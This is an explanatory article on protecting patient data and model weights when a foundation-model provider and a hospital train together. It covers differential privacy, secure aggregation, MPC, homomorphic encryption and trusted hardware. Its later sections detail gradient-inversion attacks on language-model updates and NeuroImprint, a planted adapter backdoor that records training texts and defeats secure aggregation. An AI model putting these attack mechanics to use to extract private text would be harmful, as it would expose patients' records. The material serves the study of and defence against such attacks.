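# Protecting data and model weights in federated transfer learning with foundation models

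## The parties, what each must protect, and the available protections

Federated transfer learning is a group of methods that let organisations improve each other's machine-learning models while keeping their own data and models private. Usually, a company with a large general-purpose model works with one or more organisations that have specialised data. In the example used here, a provider has a proprietary language model and a hospital has patient notes. The provider's model writes fluent general text but was trained on few real discharge summaries. The hospital has these summaries, and perhaps a small model that assigns diagnostic codes to them, but lacks the computing power to build a large model.

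Privacy law is an obstacle to the simplest solution, which would be for the hospital to send its notes to the provider for training. In *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) name the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act among the rules that make it hard to pool such data, and add that companies often consider their data too valuable to share. The hospital also cannot take back a note once the provider has it.

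The other simple solution is for the provider to send its model to the hospital, which trains it on site. A model's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run, copy or sell the model. In *Grounding Foundation Models through Federated Transfer Learning*, Kang, Fan and colleagues (2023) list this threat to ownership alongside data privacy as a main obstacle. They also list two practical obstacles: the hospital may be unable to run a model that large, and its own model probably has a different architecture, so the two parties cannot just average their weights.

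### Federated learning

Federated learning began with phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train Google's models on what people type and photograph without collecting the text and photographs. Their method sends the model to the data. A central server holds a shared model and works in rounds. At the start of each round it picks some of the participating devices or organisations, the clients, and sends them the current weights. Each client trains the model on its own examples for a while and returns the result, and the server averages what comes back. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in total and returns weights $w^k_{t+1}$, the new shared model is

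$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 notes would thus count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the average. McMahan and colleagues called this procedure federated averaging. In an older variant, each client computes and sends a single gradient (the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error). Federated averaging lets clients take many training steps before sending anything, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The gradient or change in weights that a client sends is called its update.

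McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of two neural networks would produce a working model. Each network was trained to recognise handwritten digits on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, all clients likewise begin each round from the same model.

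McMahan and colleagues claimed only that an update cannot contain more information than the data that produced it, and that it usually contains far less. They also noted that for some simple language models, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a person has typed. The hospital's notes stay in the building, but an update computed from them leaves in every round. Later work on gradient inversion recovered whole sentences from updates like these.

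### Foundation models, adapters and LoRA

Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned from one body of data on another task, usually one with less data. A foundation model is the extreme case, because its developer trains it on a very large, general collection of data and others adapt it to many tasks. The hospital's small coding model is a domain model, built for one field. Fine-tuning, the most direct form of adaptation, continues training on new examples and changes all the weights.

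Full fine-tuning is expensive, and in a federated setting every client would have to upload a complete set of weights in each round. An adapter avoids this. It is a small trainable module that developers add to a model whose original weights they leave frozen. The commonest kind today is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is simple in a precise sense: the matrix that describes the change has low rank, so that the product of two thin matrices can represent it. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer computes

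$$h = W_0 x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, has square matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers each. With $r = 4$, the two thin matrices have 98,304 numbers in total. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each attention block, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Unlike earlier adapters, which insert extra layers and slow the model down, LoRA lets the user add $BA$ to $W_0$ after training and run a model of the original size.

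LoRA reduces the hospital's traffic and the memory it needs for training, but does little to keep the provider's model secret. To compute $A$ and $B$ in the ordinary way, the hospital must run its notes through $W_0$, so it needs the 350 gigabytes of $W_0$ as well as the 35 megabytes of $A$ and $B$.

"Federated transfer learning" is older than this use of foundation models and once had a narrower meaning. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi, 2024) still defines it as a method for two clients whose datasets overlap only slightly, in which one client has labelled data and helps the other make predictions. Kang and colleagues use the term for any exchange of knowledge between the owner of a foundation model and the owners of domain data or domain models. Their broader sense fits the hospital and the provider.

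### The framework of Kang and colleagues

Kang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese bank WeBank, first posted their framework in 2023, and *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* published it in August 2025. The framework sorts the field by whose model improves. In the first setting, the server's foundation model helps clients improve their domain models, as when the provider helps the hospital build a better coding model. In the second, the hospital's knowledge improves the provider's model. In the third, both models improve together. In a special case of the third, the server has no model of its own and only averages the updates of clients that each start from a foundation model.

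All three settings share one form of objective. For the first it reads

$$\min_{W^{C_1},\dots,W^{C_K}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \ell_k(W^S, W^{C_k}) + \eta\,\epsilon_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_p \le \xi.$$

Here $W^S$ is the server's weights and $W^{C_k}$ is those of client $k$. The task loss $\ell_k$ measures how badly the models do on client $k$'s data, and $p_k$ is the importance of that client. The leakage $\epsilon_p$ measures how much private information escapes during training. The objective adds a penalty of $\eta$ for each unit of leakage, and $\xi$ is the most leakage allowed, however much accuracy more would gain. The second and third settings change which weights the minimisation adjusts and can add a loss on the server's own data.

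This formulation describes the trade-off clearly and makes it easy to see what a method leaves out. Kang and colleagues say that many of the methods they survey correspond to $\eta = 0$. These methods transfer knowledge efficiently but do not penalize leakage.

Kang and colleagues give two definitions of leakage for the formula. Differential leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability when the client's dataset contains a certain record and its probability without that record. If a certain noisy update has a probability of 3% with a patient's note in the dataset and 2% without it, the leakage for that outcome is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. Bayesian leakage measures how much the attacker's beliefs about the data change after seeing the protected information. It is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability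 distributions, and is zero when the beliefs do not change. If an attacker's confidence that a patient has a certain diagnosis rises from 50% to 90%, the leakage is about 0.32, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.83.

Kang and colleagues criticize differential leakage for ignoring what the attacker believed beforehand, which makes it poor at describing attacks such as gradient inversion. They also point out that it does not account for protections that add no noise, such as sending only part of an update. The Bayesian measure covers both. However, a bound that does not depend on the attacker's prior beliefs holds against every attacker, including one who already knows most of the patient's history, while a Bayesian figure is only as accurate as the guess about what the attacker knew.

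Both definitions have two further limitations. First, they average leakage over clients, so a low value can hide high leakage at one of them. If one hospital out of a hundred has a leakage of 10 and the others have none, the average is 0.1. Second, both measure only leakage about the clients' data. The objective has no term for how much the hospital learns about the provider's weights, although Kang and colleagues state separately that private models must not pass between the parties in plain text.

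Kang and colleagues classified existing methods by what they transfer (data, model weights or representations, which are the intermediate values a model computes), how they transfer it, what they protect, how they protect it, and how they might be attacked. Most of the methods that addressed all five points belonged to the first setting, in which the foundation model helps the clients, and most protected the clients' data against attackers who follow the protocol. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, were also an active topic, but Kang and colleagues called protection of model ownership "under-explored". The second setting had few methods, mainly offsite-tuning, in which clients train with a compressed stand-in for the server's model.

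Li and colleagues, in a 2026 version of their survey, list somewhat more protections for model owners, in two groups. The first is watermarks, which help an owner prove that a model was stolen. Some watermarks differ for each client, so they also identify who leaked the file. Watermarks deter copying but do not prevent it. The second is black-box tuning, which keeps the weights on the server and lets clients adapt the model through its public interface by adjusting their prompts. This protects the weights, but Kang and colleagues observe that the client then sends its input text, such as the hospital's notes, to the server without any protection.

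### The four assets and what crosses the wire

Black-box tuning shows why it is useful to consider each asset a party might lose separately. Kang and colleagues distinguish four: the server's data and weights, and the client's data and weights. In the example, these are the provider's training collection and language model, and the hospital's notes and coding model. The hospital's coding model is easy to overlook, but a model trained on patient notes can be commercially valuable and can also contain traces of the notes.

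The parties send each other different material depending on how they train together. The table shows what they send in the basic form of each design, before anyone adds noise or encryption, and which assets this exposes.

| Training design | Client receives | Server receives | Client's assets exposed | Server's assets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging of a whole model | Current shared weights | Updates | Data, through the updates; locally trained weights | Weights, in full; data that the weights have memorised |
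| Federated LoRA | Frozen model once, then averaged LoRA matrices | LoRA matrices | Data, through the matrices; adapter weights | Weights, in full, if the frozen model is the server's |
| Offsite-tuning | First and last layers, plus an emulator (the compressed stand-in for the middle) | Trained first and last layers | Data, through the trained layers | Weights: the end layers exactly, the middle approximately |
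| Split learning | Its part of the model, then gradients at the cut | Activations (intermediate numbers), often with labels | Data, through activations and labels | Weights: the client's part in full |
| Distillation from logits | Logits (raw scores for each possible output) or other answers | Inputs to be scored | Data, if the inputs are private | Weights, indirectly: answers allow imitation of the model |
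| Synthetic data from the server | Generated examples | Nothing, or a description of the task | None, or what the description gives away | Data that the generator repeats; some of the model's behaviour |

Some designs also transfer knowledge in the other direction. In the second setting, the hospital's model might score public texts and send the scores to the provider, or generate artificial notes for the provider to train on. The hospital's weights are then the ones at risk, because these outputs can help the provider imitate them.

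The table uses "exposed" broadly, so two designs with an entry in the same column can carry very different risks. A hospital that receives the complete weights has them without any further work. An emulator reveals an approximation of the model, and how close the approximation is depends on the compression. Activations and updates expose data only to someone who can reconstruct it from them, and how well that works has to be tested by experiment.

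### Who might attack

Researchers first classify attackers by whether they follow the protocol. A semi-honest attacker, which cryptographers also call "honest but curious", follows it and infers what it can from the messages it receives. For example, a provider might run federated averaging correctly but store every update and later try to reconstruct the notes. A malicious attacker departs from the protocol. It might alter the weights it sends to the hospital so that the next update reveals more text.

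There are also intermediate cases. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) considers a server that performs the calculation correctly but lies to clients about which other clients have dropped out, and a stronger one that can also read the memory of a limited number of clients. A claim that a protocol is "secure" means little unless one knows which of these servers it was designed to resist.

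The choice of protection also depends on the attacker's position. Hayashitani and colleagues list three possible attackers: the server, which receives each client's model; the other clients, which receive the shared model; and an outsider who intercepts the communication. Ordinary encryption of the connection protects against the outsider. They recommend secure computation, a collective name for the cryptographic methods described below, against the server, and differential privacy against other clients. A hospital in the federation never sees another hospital's update, but the averaged model it receives in each round reflects the other hospital's patients.

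Attacks also differ in aim. An attacker may try to learn the notes or the weights, which is an attack on secrecy, or to change what the trained model does, which is an attack on integrity. Li and colleagues divide attacks on integrity into untargeted ones, which make the model worse in general, and targeted ones, which produce a chosen output for chosen inputs and leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. A semi-honest party can attack only secrecy, since it changes nothing, while a malicious party can attack either. Most of the protections below are for secrecy, and some of them make attacks on integrity harder to notice.

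### Hiding the inputs and limiting the output

*Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a post by NIST, the US standards agency, with the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy hides individual updates during training, even from the party that combines them. Output privacy limits what the finished model reveals about its training data. Output privacy is necessary even if input privacy is perfect, because large models memorise some of their training examples, and attackers have extracted such examples from finished language models and image generators. If the hospitals train a model under flawless encryption and then publish it, a stranger may still be able to extract a patient's name from it.

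**Differential privacy (DP)** is the main tool for output privacy. It adds calibrated random noise so that the result of a computation is nearly the same whether or not any one record was in the data. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

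With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. With $\epsilon = 1$, it can multiply that probability by up to 2.7, and with $\epsilon = 8$ by nearly 3,000, which is a very weak worst-case guarantee. $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition.

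The usual training method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step it computes a separate gradient for every example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, sums them, and adds random noise in proportion to that length. The shortening limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise masks that change. For the hospital, how well each patient is protected depends on how a "record" is defined. If a record is one note and a patient has forty notes, the guarantee for that patient is forty times weaker (in the simple case where $\delta = 0$, $40\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$).

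Who differential privacy protects against depends on where the noise is added. If the hospital adds enough noise before it sends an update, differential privacy also limits what the server can learn about the hospital's data. If the server adds the noise after averaging, it has already seen the updates, so the protection applies only against other clients and later users of the model. Neither approach hides the provider's weights from a hospital that holds them. The noise also reduces accuracy, and Kang and colleagues describe the loss as often noticeable. LoRA can increase this loss. Li and colleagues cite work showing that noise grows when it is added to both of LoRA's thin matrices, because the model then multiplies one noisy matrix by the other.

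**Secure aggregation** provides input privacy for sums. The server in federated averaging needs only the total of the updates, and Bonawitz and colleagues designed a protocol that reveals nothing else to it. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, hold the private values 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair agrees on a random mask hidden from the server: 30 for A and B, 62 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it.

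| Hospital | Private value | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30 +62 | 97 |
| B | 7 | −30 +81 | 58 |
| C | 9 | −62 −81 | 66 |

The three numbers add up to 221, which is 21 modulo 100. This is the correct total because the masks cancel. Each number on its own looks random to the server. A real update has millions of entries, so the clients round each entry to a whole number and mask it the same way, and the server adds up the masked values for each entry.

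Clients sometimes drop out, which leaves some masks uncancelled. If A's connection fails, the server adds 58 and 66 and gets 24, while B and C's true total is 16. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split its secrets into shares and distribute them beforehand, so that enough remaining clients can restore a missing client's masks. But if A was only slow, its 97 arrives after the server has learned its masks, and the server can compute A's value, 5. To prevent this, each client also adds a second, private mask. The other clients will help the server remove either A's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

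The protocol adds little overhead by the standards of cryptography. For about a thousand clients sending a million numbers each, it needs 1.73 times the communication of sending the updates unprotected. The server's computation can be a heavier burden. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies the reconstruction of missing masks as the main bottleneck, with computation that grows with the square of the number of clients.

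Secure aggregation keeps the server and the other hospitals from seeing any single hospital's update, but it does not hide the total or the resulting model. The protection also depends on how many hospitals take part without colluding with the server. If hospitals B and C both collude with it, they can subtract their own updates from the total and reveal A's. A hospital that works alone with the provider gains nothing, because the total is its own update. A malicious server might also invent clients and subtract their updates to reveal a real client's. To prevent this, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, add an extra round of messages and a registry of identities that lets clients check that the others exist.

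The protocol also makes integrity harder to protect, because the server cannot inspect individual updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that a malicious client can then submit any parameters it likes. Problems can also go unnoticed when clients are honest. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) lists several, such as amplified bias and misplaced confidence, that can arise at some clients and that a server cannot detect without access to local data or outputs. For example, a model's average performance might look fine even though it fails on one hospital's elderly patients.

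**Secure multi-party computation (MPC)** lets several parties compute a result from private inputs while each input stays hidden from the others. Secure aggregation is a special case of it. A common technique splits every number into random shares. Suppose the hospital's number is 12 and the provider's is 30, again modulo 100. The hospital splits 12 into 47 and 65, keeps 47 and sends 65. The provider splits 30 into 81 and 49, keeps 49 and sends 81. The hospital then adds 47 and 81 to get 28, and the provider adds 65 and 49 to get 14. These results add up to 42, the sum of the two private numbers, although each party has received only a random-looking share of the other's input.

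The example also shows a limit of MPC. Once both parties know that the sum is 42, each can subtract its own number to find the other's. MPC hides everything except the agreed result, so the parties have to consider what that result reveals. This matters less when the result is a large model's answer to a question about a note, because a single answer determines neither the weights nor, for the most part, the note. MPC can then hide the notes from the provider and the weights from the hospital. The obstacle is overhead. Adding shares takes almost no extra work, but multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages, and the non-linear functions inside a language model require many more.

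**Homomorphic encryption (HE)** achieves a similar result with less communication between the parties. It allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, someone who has the encryptions of 5 and 7 can combine them into an encryption of 12 without learning any of the three numbers. If the hospitals share a key that the server lacks, the server can add up their encrypted updates and return a total that only the hospitals can read. In this arrangement, the server sees neither the updates nor the new model. HE can also be used to run the provider's model on a hospital's note. The hospital encrypts the note under its own key, the provider runs the model on the encrypted note, and the hospital decrypts the answer. This keeps the note hidden from the provider without giving the hospital the weights.

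Homomorphic encryption supports addition and multiplication but handles other functions poorly, so designers replace parts of the model with approximations. Kang and colleagues report that these approximations reduced accuracy in one early system for the language model BERT, which also revealed intermediate results. A less demanding compromise encrypts only the most sensitive part of each update and leaves the rest readable. Kang and colleagues found that most work on both MPC and homomorphic encryption concerned using finished models, and that training needed further advances. Li and colleagues judge that neither method scales well enough for large deployments.

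A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** relies on hardware instead. It is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents even with full control of the operating system. The hospital could send encrypted notes to a TEE on the provider's computers, where the provider's model trains on them at close to ordinary speed. This keeps the provider from seeing the notes, and the weights never leave its premises. Alternatively, the provider could send encrypted weights to a TEE at the hospital.

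Attestation gives the hospital reason to believe that the protected area is real and that the program inside does what the provider promised. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The hospital releases the key that decrypts its notes only after it has checked the signature and confirmed that the fingerprint matches that of a program it has examined. Kang and colleagues describe a system by Huang and colleagues that fine-tunes clients' models inside such protected areas and encrypts all messages between them. It is one of the few systems in their survey that aim to protect both the clients' data and the clients' models.

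A trusted execution environment needs much less computation than MPC or HE, but the hospital has to trust that the manufacturer has kept its keys safe and that there are no side channels. Side channels are physical traces, such as timing or memory access patterns, that let an operator infer what happens inside. Attestation also proves only which program is running, so the signature will be valid even if that program writes patient names into a log file.

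## How a server can reconstruct clients' text from their updates

Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the update they produced. In the running example, the provider acts as the server and could use this attack to recover the hospital's notes. A semi-honest server can invert the updates from ordinary training, while a malicious one first alters the model or adapter it sends to clients. In experiments, malicious servers have defeated secure aggregation this way, but the altered files contain traces that a hospital can look for.

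### Reading an example off a single neuron

The attacks exploit a property of the linear layer, the commonest building block of neural networks. A neuron in such a layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive:

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b).$$

Training requires the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to each weight. Let $g = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial h$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. If the neuron is active, the chain rule gives

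$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = g, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial w}{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial b}.$$

Suppose the input is (0.2, −0.5, 0.8) and $g$ is −0.3. The client sends the gradients (−0.06, 0.15, −0.24) for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. The server divides the three weight gradients by the bias gradient and gets (0.2, −0.5, 0.8), the exact input. If the client instead sends the changes in its weights and bias after one step of plain gradient descent, the learning rate multiplies all four numbers and cancels in the division.

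With text, the input is a list of embeddings. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The server has the same lookup table, so it can identify a token from its recovered embedding.

The division fails once two examples activate the same neuron. Suppose a second input, (0.6, 0.1, −0.4), has a $g$ of −0.1. The client sends only the sums, (−0.12, 0.14, −0.20) and −0.4, and the division gives (0.3, −0.35, 0.5), a weighted average of the two inputs. Most work on gradient inversion tries to undo or prevent this mixing.

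### Inverting the updates of honest training

In early attacks on text, the server started from a random guess, computed the gradient that guess would have produced, and adjusted the guess until its gradient was close to the client's. This method suits images, whose pixels can change gradually, better than text, which is made of discrete tokens. LAMP, one of the better attacks of this kind, recovered about 7% of the words when the language model was GPT-2 and each batch held eight film reviews.

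Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, recovered virtually all of them. They used the fact that a vocabulary is finite, so the server can test every token in it against the gradient. The test builds on an observation that Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024) had used in *SPEAR*, the first attack to reconstruct batches of more than one example exactly. A transformer's attention layer, which lets each token draw on the others, begins by multiplying the embeddings by a weight matrix $W$. Let $Z$ hold the embeddings of all $b$ tokens in the batch, one per row, and let $Q = ZW$. Then

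$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q},$$

so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's embeddings. If an embedding has $d$ numbers and $b$ is smaller than $d$, these sums fill only a $b$-dimensional slice of the space, known as their span. The embeddings of the batch's own tokens lie in the span (given a condition on $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ that usually holds in practice), and other tokens almost certainly do not.

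For example, if a note has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), then in any weighted sum of these embeddings the third number equals the first plus the second. A token with the embedding (2, 1, 0) does not fit this pattern, so the server can infer that it was not in the note.

DAGER applies the test twice. The server first checks every token at every position against the gradient of the first attention layer. This gives it a set of tokens for each position but doesn't show which tokens belong to the same text. The server then assembles the texts from left to right using the second layer. In models that generate text, the second layer's input at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Once the server has recovered "Patient denies", it can run each candidate for the third token through the first layer and keep those whose result lies in the span of the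 second layer's gradient. In BERT and similar models, the input at each position also depends on later tokens, so the server has to test whole texts instead. With BERT, the word overlap on film reviews had already fallen to 37% at a batch size of eight.

For text-generating models, the embedding size limits the total number of tokens in a batch that the attack can handle. This limit is 768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. On film reviews, the word overlap for GPT-2 was 98% with a batch of 32, 3% with 64 and zero with 128, while for LLaMA-2 it was still 99.7% with 128. Larger models therefore leak more under this attack. Even with GPT-2, the attack perfectly recovered a single legal text of 512 tokens. Discharge summaries are long, however, and eight notes of 512 tokens already reach LLaMA-2's limit. Taking several training steps before sending an update helped little. After ten local passes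 over 16 short reviews, Petrov and colleagues still recovered 95% of the words.

In *SOMP*, published in March, Li and Li (2026) address updates that mix several long texts. The server searches for a small set of texts whose gradients add up to the observed one. It first scores tokens by how well they fit the gradients of the attention layer's separate parts, called heads. A token from the batch tends to fit many heads, while a wrong one may fit a single head by chance. The server composes many candidate texts from the best tokens, favouring those that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently. It then computes the gradient each candidate would produce alone and picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the observed one. It subtracts what this candidate explains, picks the best match for the remainder, and repeats this until it has as many texts as the batch contained. In Li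 and Li's tests, removing this final selection harmed reconstruction more than removing any other component.

Li and Li tested SOMP on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At a batch size of eight, SOMP scored 73.5 out of 100 for overlap with the original texts, and DAGER scored 39.2. At 16, the scores were 76.4 and 31.6. Li and Li label some of these figures as different overlap measures in different tables, so the gap between the attacks is more informative than the scores. On single reviews the two attacks were almost equal, which suggests that DAGER had difficulty because long texts were mixed together, not only because they were long. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. With GPT-2 on a consumer graphics card, SOMP's fastest setting took 11 minutes for a batch of 16 long reviews, while DAGER took 19.

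Adding noise sharply weakened SOMP. With GPT-2 and one short review at a time, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.00001 to 0.0001 reduced the word overlap from 78% to 27%. Li and Li did not clip the gradients or calculate an $\epsilon$, so the experiment does not show what level of differential privacy would stop the attack.

Secure aggregation hinders both attacks because they need an update that mixes few texts. If ten hospitals each trained on 50 notes before reporting, the server would receive one combined update for all 500 notes, about four times the largest batch that Li and Li tried.

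### NeuroImprint: an adapter that records its training examples

A malicious server can get past this obstacle. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes NeuroImprint, an attack that turns an adapter into a privacy backdoor, a planted module that stores training examples in its weights so that the attacker can read them later. The module sits beside the model's embedding layer and receives each text's embeddings. The model adds the module's output to these embeddings before passing them to its remaining layers.

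The module's first layer projects each token's BERT embedding from 768 numbers down to 64. The server chooses the 64 directions in which the embeddings of the model's vocabulary differ most, so that the shortened embeddings still identify tokens well. The module then joins a text's shortened embeddings end to end, so a 384-token note becomes one list of 24,576 numbers instead of almost 295,000.

This list enters the memorisation layer, in which each neuron is meant to record one note. All its neurons have the same random weights, so they compute the same score for a given note. They differ only in their biases, which act as thresholds. To set the thresholds, the server runs its own similar dataset through the module and divides the range of scores into intervals that are equally likely to contain a note's score. With 2,000 neurons, each interval should contain the scores of about one note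 in 2,000.

The usual activation function, which passes on every positive value, would spoil this arrangement. Suppose three neighbouring neurons have thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2, and a note scores 1.7. The neurons at 1.0 and 1.5 would both fire, and a neuron with a very low threshold would fire for almost every note. Earlier attacks accepted this overlap and separated the notes by subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons, which requires access to the raw gradients. Shi and colleagues instead give the activation function an upper limit. If $z_i$ is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold of neuron $i$, their range-limited function is

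$$\text{RaLU}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } 0 < z_i < \text{width of interval } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The neuron with threshold 1.0 has an interval 0.5 wide. The note exceeds that threshold by 0.7, which puts it outside the interval, so the neuron stays inactive. The neuron with threshold 1.5 has an interval 0.7 wide, and the note exceeds that threshold by 0.2, which puts it inside. Only this neuron fires, so the note changes only this neuron's weights.

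This also solves a problem with Adam and AdamW, the optimisers that most developers use for fine-tuning. They keep running averages of each weight's past gradients and squared gradients, and use both to compute each change to the weight. If a neuron fires for several notes one after another, its final weights mix the notes together, and the server cannot separate them without the averages, which never leave the hospital. This mixing doesn't happen when a neuron fires only once. Its averages were zero beforehand, so Adam moves each of its weights up or down by about the same amount, depending only on the sign of the gradient.

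The neuron from the first example had a gradient of (−0.06, 0.15, −0.24) for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam's first step changes the weights by about (0.001, −0.001, 0.001) and the bias by about 0.001. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (1, −1, 1), the signs of the input (0.2, −0.5, 0.8). The server gets 64 signs for each token, which is often sufficient to find the token or a similar one. With plain gradient descent (SGD), it gets the input numbers themselves. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a text about the singer Beyoncé was recovered word for word under SGD, but under AdamW "announced a hiatus from her music career" became "announced several hiatus beside hers music career".

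Clients might notice if the module made the model worse, so the module's last layer adds the same number to every entry of an embedding. In a model such as BERT, the next step is layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their spread. For example, the embedding (2, 4, 9) has an average of 5. Adding 3 to each entry gives (5, 7, 12), which has an average of 8. Subtracting the average gives (−3, −1, 4) in both cases, and the spread is also the same, so the rest of the model receives the same numbers with or without the module.

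The disguise cannot be perfect, because if the module's output had no effect on the loss, the gradient reaching its neurons would be zero and they would record nothing. The recoveries show that some gradient does reach them, and it can be tiny because the division cancels the size of $g$. Qwen2 and Llama 3.2, two of the models in the experiments, normalise without subtracting the average, so the added number does not cancel there. Shi and colleagues found that when GPT-2 classified news articles, its accuracy with the module was within about one percentage point of its accuracy without it.

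### Sending the victim a different adapter

If every hospital received this module, the server could read notes from the sum of updates that secure aggregation gives it, but would not know which hospital each note came from. To target one hospital, the server sends it the working module and sends the others a version whose thresholds all lie at the extreme end of the range of scores. Almost none of the others' notes activate a neuron, so their copies of the module barely change, and the sum is almost entirely the targeted hospital's update.

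In the earlier example, where hospitals A, B and C had the values 5, 7 and 9, the attack amounts to making B and C submit 0, so the total is A's 5. The masks still cancel correctly, but the server exploits the fact that secure aggregation does not guarantee that all clients trained the same model. Recovery was about equally good with 5 clients and with 25.

### How much text NeuroImprint recovered

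Shi and colleagues simulated ten clients with 800 examples each and protected their updates with secure aggregation. The victim trained for 16 steps on batches of 50, which is one pass over its data. The server's module had 2,000 neurons. They ran the attack on BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B with four datasets: news articles (AG News), questions about encyclopaedia passages (SQuAD), questions about medical records (EMRQA-mSQuAD) and mathematics problems (GSM8K, which they did not test on BERT). The server's own dataset was a further 2,000 examples from the same source. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the models. Similarity compares the meaning of the original and the reconstruction, and 1 is a perfect match.

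| Dataset | Maximum tokens | Recovered, SGD | Similarity, SGD | Recovered, AdamW | Similarity, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 128 | 66.5–77.4% | 0.99–1.00 | 62.7–74.6% | 0.77–0.83 |
| SQuAD | 384 | 64.2–75.0% | 0.98–1.00 | 53.1–77.2% | 0.67–0.93 |
| EMRQA-mSQuAD | 384 | 68.8–79.6% | 0.96–0.97 | 72.3–75.1% | 0.77–0.85 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 60.8–70.6% | 0.95–0.98 | 59.5–65.4% | 0.52–0.87 |

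The abstract gives a recovery rate of 59% to 79%, but the lowest result was 53.1%, for Qwen2 on SQuAD with AdamW. The attack can also recover a large share of the examples but reproduce them poorly. With GPT-2 and AdamW, it recovered 65.4% of the mathematics problems at an average similarity of only 0.52. The results on medical records matter most for the hospital, and the attack recovered at least two-thirds of those examples with every model and both optimisers.

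Collisions probably account for most of the missing examples. If 800 notes fall at random into 2,000 intervals, each note has about a 67% chance ($e^{-0.4}$) of having an interval to itself. In further tests, adding neurons raised the recovery rate but did not change the quality of the copies. Shi and colleagues advise the attacker to have more than twice as many neurons as the victim has examples.

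### What the attack requires of the hospital

For the attack to work, the hospital has to accept a custom adapter at the embedding layer, with an activation function that no ordinary adapter uses. In practice, this means running the provider's model code as well as loading its weights. The rest of the model can use LoRA, and Shi and colleagues recovered 63% to 80% of the examples with that setup. The memorisation layer cannot be a LoRA module, because two thin matrices cannot hold a separate record of every note. This makes the backdoor large. Recording 2,000 examples takes about 200 megabytes with Llama 3.2, while the LoRA file for the far larger GPT-3 took 35 megabytes.

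The provider also needs a dataset that resembles the hospital's notes, or it will set the thresholds in the wrong places. Shi and colleagues tested mismatched datasets with GPT-2, and recovery ranged from 24.5% to 73.5%. They conclude that data from a specialised field transfers better than general data, but their results for medical records suggest the opposite. When the server set its thresholds with SQuAD's general questions, it recovered 58% of the medical-record examples under SGD and 65% under AdamW, compared with 53% and 57% when it used MedQuAD, a set of consumer health questions. A provider without any clinical text could therefore still mount a damaging attack.

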